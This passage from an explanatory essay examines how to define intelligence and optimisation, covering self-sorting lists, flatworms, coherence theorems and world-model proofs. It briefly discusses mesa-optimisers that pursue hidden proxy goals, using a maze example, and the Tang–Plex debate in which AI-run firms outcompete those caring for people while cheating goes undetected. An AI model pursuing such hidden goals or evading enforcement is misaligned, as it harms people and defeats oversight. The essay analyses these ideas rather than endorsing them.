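Removing the central program let Zhang and colleagues mix the methods, and they gave each number one of two at random. The numbers could not detect which method a neighbour used, but those with the same method tended to cluster partway through the sorting. As a control, the researchers ran lists in which the numbers had two different labels but all used the same method.

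| Methods in the list | Peak share of like neighbours | Peak in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

With random labels, the share starts at 0.5. The controls presumably peak above 0.5 because the share varies by chance and the peak is its highest value. The fair comparison is therefore with the controls, and it shows a real but modest effect. The share returns to 0.5 by the end because the final order depends only on the numbers.

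Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed can explain the clusters. The selection version needs only about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as the others, so the numbers that use it may reach their part of the list first and stay together until the rest catch up. The researchers tested this with lists that contained ten copies each of ten values, where a cluster could last without spoiling the order. Clusters persisted to the end in both mixtures that included selection. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked at 0.63 after 13% of the run.

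Surprisingly, then, they also describe the clustering as able to "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69. A process can reach a value without aiming for it. Flint's test would be to scatter the clusters partway through and see whether they form again at the same level.

In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim passes on a broader criticism that Brett Hall made on a podcast. The criticism is that once every number acts for itself, one is studying a system of many simple agents rather than the original algorithm. John Conway's Game of Life showed in 1970 that such systems can produce complex patterns. Hall is right that the subject has changed, but Zhang and colleagues describe the change openly, and they found dips in sortedness in the traditional versions as well. vladiim goes too far in saying that agents with different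 strategies will "of course" separate, because one couldn't have predicted from this that clusters would last in two of the three mixtures but not in the other.

Levin could accept that a sorted list has very little intelligence, since he thinks intelligence is a matter of degree. A better objection is that we learn almost nothing new about the list by describing its goal, because its rules are as short as any such description. We learn much more about the flatworm this way, because "It will rebuild a worm with one head" predicts the result of many different cuts, and no known description of the molecular steps is nearly as short.

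The description has limits even for the worm. *Collective intelligence* considers a worm in which researchers replace half of the stem cells with those of another species and then cut off the head. The new head might match one species, be a hybrid, or keep switching between the two shapes, and no existing model predicts which. Saying that the cells pursue a target shape doesn't help either, because the two species' cells have different targets.

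### The bottle cap

A definition that includes flatworms also includes much else. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley constrains the future, and so does a coin weighted so heavily that it always lands heads. If intelligence is read as narrowing the range of possible futures, both score more than zero bits.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, gave a more awkward example, a bottle cap, which people don't normally consider an optimiser. The cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and the arrangements with every molecule inside are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements. A 300-millilitre bottle holds about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules. If the baseline gives each of them an even chance of being outside, the cap scores about 10<sup>25</sup> bits, 22 orders of magnitude more than the sorting program.

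Flint replies that the cap fails his definition because the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a drop placed on the table has no tendency to go back. But this result, as in other cases, depends on how the observer describes the states. Under a description that includes the water's surface, the bottle and water are an optimising system, because the surface becomes level again after you shake the bottle.

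Filan's second example is the human liver. Someone whose liver fails can't earn money, so if we compare outcomes with and without the liver, the liver seems responsible for the person's whole income. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd result but gives up a distinction that is sometimes useful, such as the one in the valley between the robot, which lifted the ball over the barrier, and the grass, which didn't.

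The critical review of Flint's essay raises a larger problem. It argues that if we worry about "optimization risks" in general, we have to include bacteria, which optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, and these need very different remedies from AI. The review holds that agents combine optimisation with learning. An agent can steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in, much as Legg and Hutter's formula requires. A ball cannot do this, because it can only follow whatever slope is there.

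### A search on the inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal process, not by what it achieves. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. This definition excludes a bottle cap because the cap runs no search, even though its designer searched by considering various ways to keep water in a bottle.

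A bottle cap has a purpose but doesn't pursue a goal. One can still invent an objective for it and say that it maximises behaving exactly like a bottle cap, but this is the same empty kind of utility function that fits the twitching robot.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted this definition because training an AI system involves a search, and they were concerned that the trained system might run its own search for something else. They imagine a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might skilfully find its way to a red object. Its behaviour in training would not have revealed this, because reaching a door and reaching something red were the same thing.

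The flatworm almost certainly fails the test Hubinger and colleagues propose, because nothing in the Wnt gradient compares possible worms and picks the best. A stored target shape wouldn't change this, since a thermostat stores a target temperature without searching through options. Hubinger's group makes a similar point about plants, which they think follow rules that evolution selected and aren't trying to achieve anything.

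Natural selection is harder to classify. It tries many candidates, and Hubinger and colleagues treat it as the optimiser that produced human brains, though they warn that the analogy won't hold up under intense scrutiny. But nature contains no explicit statement of fitness. Some organisms just leave more descendants than others. A strict reading of the definition therefore excludes natural selection but includes the computer programs that imitate it, because programmers write a fitness score into them.

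The strict reading may also exclude clearer cases. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching ahead, so under this reading it isn't an optimiser unless its weights implement a search. The strict reading may even exclude people. Hubinger and colleagues count them as optimisers because their brains run goal-directed algorithms, but nobody can yet identify a part of the brain that explicitly represents what a person wants.

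| System | Flint's definition | Internal search for an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap with the water already inside | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | No |
| Self-sorting list | Yes | No |
| Flatworm | Yes | No, as far as anyone knows |
| Natural selection | Only where a population settles | Yes, if fitness needn't be explicit |
| Go network that doesn't look ahead | Yes, against players it can beat | No, unless it contains a hidden search |
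| Sealed Moon computer that finds a plan | Yes, if it recovers from disturbances | Yes |

The unusual optimisers that pass the search test are the ones that work most like a person weighing up options. The test may suit Hubinger and colleagues' purpose, but using it as a general definition would bring back the fault Yudkowsky tried to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Whether steady success at many tasks requires internal search is a separate question.

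Searching is also less distinct from rolling downhill than it appears in the table. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, and the usual one is gradient descent, the method in Flint's program for √2. That program keeps one guess at a time and adjusts it according to the slope at that point. A ball sinking slowly through syrup on a gentle slope does practically the same thing, so it is hard to see why the program would count as searching and the ball would not.

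The ball follows the shape of the ground just as closely as the program follows its formula, even if only the program's curve counts as an explicit objective. A more useful difference is how easily each can be given a new target. Changing one digit in the program, from x² − 2 to x² − 3, sends it to √3, while changing the lowest point of a valley means moving a lot of earth. A short exposure to a drug was enough to change the body that a flatworm rebuilds, so in this respect the worm is closer to the program than to the ball.

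## Whether powerful optimisers come to resemble one another

Someone can accept all the examples of unusual optimisers and still defend the definition. A flatworm can rebuild its body from a sliver, for example, but it will never have large effects on the world. On this view, several pressures push anything that can shape the world on a large scale towards pursuing outcomes consistently. A theory of agency that starts with such systems would lose little, because the optimisers it leaves out are either weak or will change as they gain power.

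The defence draws on theorems about consistent preferences, the effects of design and competition, and a recent proof about what versatile agents must know. These support different kinds of resemblance, and optimisers can be alike in some ways but not others. For example, two chess players may know the same openings and rank positions equally consistently but aim for opposite results, and one of them may be a program.

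### Coherence theorems

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, summarises the broad claim of such theorems, which is that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if its behaviour fits no consistent ordering of preferences. A strategy is dominated if another would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Tversky's student in the money pump followed a dominated strategy, since refusing every trade would have saved five cents.

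A further premise of the defence is that very capable machines won't follow dominated strategies. Its conclusion is that they will act as if they were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The best-known theorem cited for this is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which give outcomes with stated probabilities, and it has four conditions:

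- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

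Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem is not about dominated strategies. Neither are two similar theorems that people often cite. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs will accept bets that lose money overall, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem also covers dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley concludes that no theorem proves what the defence needs. Money pumps are meant to prove it instead, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent will respond to offers.

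### The egg and the album

Thornley concentrates on completeness because the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions assume it. His example is an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it might still have no preference, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

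Such an agent could trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without going against any preference. It would end up with something it likes less than what it had. But nothing forces it to make the second trade, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents it. Under this rule, the agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg it keeps the album. He shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can think ahead, the rule protects it from every pump of this type and never makes it act against a preference.

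One reader replied that hardly anyone had made the strong claim Thornley attacks. Most of the people he quotes say only that an incoherent agent would do worse in some situations, which may never arise. It is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that is coherent except about one tiny matter that never comes up.

That is a fair description of what a defender needs, since near-coherence would be enough. But the defence then depends on which situations arise and how much an agent loses in them, and we can't derive either from a theorem about preferences. An agent that follows Thornley's rule could also have gaps throughout its preferences.

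Gaps in an agent's preferences cause trouble for optimisation power too. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, half involving eggs and half involving albums, and the agent can rank the outcomes within each half but can't compare an egg with an album. No other outcome ranks at least as high as the best egg, so an agent that gets it scores 10 bits. If we instead count every outcome that doesn't rank lower, we include all 512 albums, and the score falls to log₂(1,024/513), or about 1 bit. The formula as written gives the first answer, but it also gives 1 bit for the worst egg, only because the agent can't compare eggs with albums.

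*A simple toy coherence theorem*, from 2024, defends coherence arguments by proving a result in a restricted setting, where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state and only the final state has any value. For example, suppose an agent can move between any of three rooms at every step but always stays in whichever room it starts in. If it starts in the kitchen, staying is best only if neither of the other rooms is worth more. The same goes for the other two starting rooms, so the agent can be maximising the value of its final room only if it values all three equally.

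This gives coherence some content, but an agent that follows the simple rule "Stay where you are" counts as incoherent. The rule fails because it concerns how the agent behaves from wherever it starts, and in this setting only the final outcome can have value. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected more broadly that people move from the harmless claim that we can represent a system as a utility maximiser to the alarming claim that it works like one inside, without arguing for the second.

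### What an observer could see

Even a perfect theorem about preferences might imply little about behaviour. Ngo points out that the standard conditions apply to preferences at a single moment, among hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities. Real agents act over time, with imperfect information, and an observer sees only the choices they make.

The observer also has to guess what the agent believes. Suppose a man walks fully dressed into the sea every morning and comes out soaked. His behaviour is coherent if he wants to cross on dry land and started out almost certain that the sea would part for him one day. We could insist on reasonable starting beliefs, but, as Ngo says, people don't agree on what makes them reasonable.

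As a repair, a commenter on Ngo's essay suggested grouping together all the trajectories that no optimisation process in our world is likely to tell apart, and allowing preferences only between groups. Since nothing is likely to care about the exact order of a robot's random twitches, the twitching robot could no longer count as a perfect maximiser.

This is better than a list of features that people find important, because it could include a feature that natural selection or a training program responds to but that we have never thought of. It also makes coherence a question about how agents are made and which faults that process corrects.

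### What selection removes

Grace describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change an agent, none of which requires anyone to know the theorems. The agent may reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process may make it more coherent, or it may lose to coherent competitors.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, accepts that such a pressure exists but says that, for all we know, it may often be too weak to matter. It also presumably doesn't affect things without preferences, since their choices can't thwart any. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes a powerful agent from a highly optimised one. He accepts that someone might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, and then keep it from improving itself. He gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to threaten our existence would have been through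 strong, general optimisation.

Selection can act only on faults that cause a disadvantage. After many generations of natural selection, side-blotched lizards still have three strategies, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, because this cycle doesn't put the population at a disadvantage against anything. An agent with gaps in its preferences could survive in the same way if nobody ever offered it a sequence of trades that exploited them.

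*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* discusses some evidence that more intelligent things behave less coherently. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein based this claim on people's rankings of various animals, organisations and machines. A reader objected that the pattern may not carry over to AI, because people develop AI very differently from how animals evolved. The rankings are also opinions rather than measurements of behaviour, and the questions may mix several meanings of "coherent". But one example from the wider discussion is hard to dismiss. Google is probably less coherent than it was with fewer than ten employees, and it has far more influence on the world.

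### Merging instead of winning

Competition might also produce something other than a single winner. In 2025 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital affairs minister, discussed this with an AI safety researcher who writes as Plex, comparing symbiogenesis with convergent consequentialism. In symbiogenesis, one organism comes to live inside another and together they form a new organism, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with larger cells. Convergent consequentialism is the idea that strong agents of every kind end up choosing actions for their results and seeking power to achieve those results.

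Plex argued that a stronger agent sees further ahead, so it can steer towards states that let it steer even better. Agents that spend resources on anything else fall behind. Suppose one AI-run company reinvests everything and grows by 10% a round, while another also looks after people and grows by 9%. After 100 rounds the first is 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 9,300 times as large. Few institutions last long enough for this to matter if a round takes a year, but if a round takes a second, 1,000 rounds take 17 minutes.

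Tang replied that stronger agents can absorb weaker ones instead of replacing them, and that a mitochondrion still has some agency inside its cell. Tang also argued that a slow community can shape a much faster one, citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that wheat domesticated farmers as much as they domesticated wheat. Plex doubted that people would accept the position of a mitochondrion, and thought that competition would erode any influence they had left.

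The sums support Plex's argument only if the companies follow different rules. If both must spend the same amount on looking after people, both grow by 9% and neither outgrows the other. Plex agreed that a group of powerful minds with shared values could enforce such a rule, but argued that detecting cheating takes far more resources than hiding it. The dispute is therefore about enforcement, and neither side offered evidence that would settle it.

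Merging matters for a definition of intelligence because it changes where the system's boundary lies. Tang mentioned a theory by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas in which a merged system can look like one agent from outside and like many from inside. A score in bits would then measure the whole system's effect on the world, but not how its parts resolve their disagreements.

### What versatile agents must know

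The defence has firmer support when it comes to knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. By a world model, they mean an estimate of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
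- The agent sees the whole state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and it can specify actions as well as states.
- For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability of a transition, someone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

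$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimated probability that a door opens is off by at most about 0.07 if the true probability is 0.5. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate has to know this probability to within about 0.02 if its goals have up to 10,001 sub-goals. But an agent may know very little about rare events. If the door opens 1% of the time, the error limit for the first agent is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

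In the proof, an agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot is going to press a button ten times, and each press has a 70% chance of opening a door. We ask it to make the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen, so we don't need to look inside the robot or watch the door. The second goal is more likely to succeed when *r* is 6 (65%), but the first is more likely to succeed when *r* is 7 (62%). A perfect agent therefore switches to the first goal at 7, so we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the agent switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

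Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's last condition. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also covers less general agents by using goals made from only two different sub-goals.

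The theorem doesn't hold for agents that need only an immediate result. An agent that has to open a door on its next step needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. A number in the self-sorting list is similar, since it only has to compare itself with its neighbours.

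The theorem also doesn't cover a system that can't take a new goal as an input. A flatworm can rebuild its body, but it can't be given a different goal, such as fetching a key. The same is true of a machine with one fixed aim, although an aim as large as filling a planet with paperclips would presumably involve many smaller tasks. The result is therefore about versatility rather than power. It gives good reason to expect versatile agents to share a lot of knowledge about the same environment, but not to expect them to have the same goals.

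This is still more than some older theorems showed. Leonard Savage proved that we can treat an agent with suitably consistent preferences as having particular beliefs and utilities, but those beliefs needn't be true. Richens and colleagues note that we might even be able to assign beliefs and utilities to a policy that acts at random. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 supposedly proved that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it really shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must act without randomness, which it could do by taking the same action in every state. So an agent doesn't need to know anything to minimise entropy, which the narrowing reading rewards.

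### The agent structure problem

Two systems with the same knowledge can still work differently inside. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, uses the term "agent structure problem" for the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. An agent-like structure might consist of a model of the world, a representation of what the agent wants, and a procedure that uses both to choose actions.

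The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which lists every history of observations a system could have and the right action for each. A robot controlled by a good enough table would behave exactly like a robot that plans, but it would only be looking up each action. So behaviour alone can't guarantee any particular structure.

The table would be enormous. If the robot gets one of four readings at each step, there are 4<sup>100</sup> possible histories of 100 readings, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>. That is more entries than there are atoms in the Earth, while a program that plans might fit on a memory stick. Altair therefore looks for a theorem about systems that do well in many environments and also have fairly short descriptions. It would supply the missing step in the defence by showing that the powerful systems we are likely to meet are built like agents.

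A limit on length rules out the giant table but not every shortcut. A Go network that plays well without looking ahead is far smaller than a table of all Go positions, and it may have no part that compares plans. To exclude such networks, a theorem would have to show that shortcuts stop working as tasks become more varied. That is plausible but harder to prove.

The world-model theorem doesn't show that powerful optimisers resemble one another internally, because it applies to lookup tables too. If a table succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, we can work out the environment's probabilities from its entries, although no part of the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Whoever filled in the table probably had to plan, so the structure we expected to find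 in the table may be in its maker instead.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that AI systems will continue to differ from people. The paper calls an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks or acts like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. A system can be both, since it might talk like a person but use very different mechanisms to do it.

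Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image recognition as an example. Tiny changes that people can't see may cause a program to label a picture wrongly, and critics often conclude that the program never understood pictures. But other researchers found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which several groups of animals evolved separately under similar pressures, but with different wings that work well in different conditions. They add that optical illusions fool people, but no one concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

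They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, so they agree with Yudkowsky that goals matter. But they reject a single scale, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight them. Suppose one system scores 20 points for navigation and 2 for mathematics, while another scores 4 and 14. The first leads by 22 to 18 if both skills count equally, but the second leads by 32 to 24 if mathematics counts double.

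A defender can answer that influence on the world supplies the weights, since some abilities contribute more to it than others. But those weights hold only for one world at one time, because they change with the surroundings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost all human plans would fail in interstellar space, just as a language model would fail in a desert without electricity. The choice of weights matters less when one system is better than another at everything, but they doubt that we will soon meet an AI that beats us at practically every intellectual task, because its architecture and weak points will differ from ours.

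They therefore disagree with the defence less than they first appear to. Strange systems could all pursue outcomes consistently and still fail in ways nobody expected. A theory based on coherent pursuit might predict where such a system was heading without predicting the mistake that stopped it.

### Impossible or only unlikely

Whether a theory can safely leave out a type of agent depends on why that type is missing. A giant lookup table is logically possible but would be too large to build anywhere. A small table is easy to build, but nobody would expect it to run a country, though that would not hold everywhere.

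Logic and mathematics constrain every agent. For example, if the combination lock gives no feedback, no strategy does better on average than trying each string in turn. The world-model theorem is another such constraint, provided its conditions hold.

An agent also has to last long enough to act. It must stay distinct from its surroundings while taking in energy and information from them, which creates pressure to monitor them. This may explain why living things share some purposes, such as staying intact. But it applies less to a program that engineers run, repair and supply with power.

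Natural selection depends much more on circumstances. Each generation starts from what the last one left, so the creatures we know reflect a particular history on one planet and are not a fair sample of possible agents. Engineers can skip steps that evolution had to take, although they have limits of their own.

Most bacteria stay within such limits, but some exist slightly outside them. From the way the contents of a cell change with its size, biologists have predicted that a bacterium of about 1,000 cubic micrometres would consist entirely of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, and that one of about a thousandth of a cubic micrometre would be all DNA. The smallest real bacteria are below the lower limit and have reduced genomes. Above the upper limit are the giants of the genus *Thiomargarita*, in which about 98% of the cell is storage space, which needs few proteins. These exceptions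 live where the benefits of an unusual size outweigh the drawbacks.

The case for coherent optimisers mostly concerns what is likely. A mind with gaps in its preferences, or one that insists on staying in whichever room it starts in, is still logically possible. Competition might make such minds rare, but they might still do well where nobody exploits their oddities. It is therefore reasonable for a theory to begin with coherent agents, but their being more likely is a weak reason to exclude other minds from the definition of intelligence. People could also deliberately build an uncommon type of AI system.

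### One concept or several

One option is to keep a single narrow concept, steering, and accept that it doesn't cover everything people call intelligent. It is the right concept for someone who wants to know which systems will decide what happens on a large scale, and it lets us compare machines, companies and species without knowing how they work. But a sealed computer and a scrupulous agent score low on it for reasons that have little to do with their ability, and bottle caps score very high.

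The alternative is to use separate concepts for the different things that the unusual optimisers do well:

| Concept | Possible measure | What it explains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Optimisation power | Why only one of the Moon computers marks the surface | Someone has to supply a baseline and a ranking of outcomes |
| Solving | Success on a chosen class of problems | Why the two Moon computers are equally good planners | Someone has to choose the class and read the answers |
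| Exploring | The range of behaviours a search finds | Why novelty search gets through the hard maze | Someone has to decide which differences count |
| Self-maintenance | The disturbances a system can recover from | Why a flatworm regrows its head | Simple things, such as water settling in a bottle, qualify too |

Separate concepts make it easier to describe a system that is strong in one respect and weak in another. We can say that a theorem prover is excellent at solving and does no steering, without deciding how intelligent it is overall. But the concepts don't rank systems overall, so a government couldn't use them to decide which of two AI systems to worry about first. Researchers would also need to prove results for each concept separately, because a theorem about steering might not hold for exploring.

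One of these abilities can also turn into another. A sealed computer's plans begin to matter as soon as someone connects it to the outside world. Someone who used all four concepts would know about the plans beforehand, but would still need a theory of how an ability to solve problems becomes an ability to steer the future, including who is likely to connect the computer and why.
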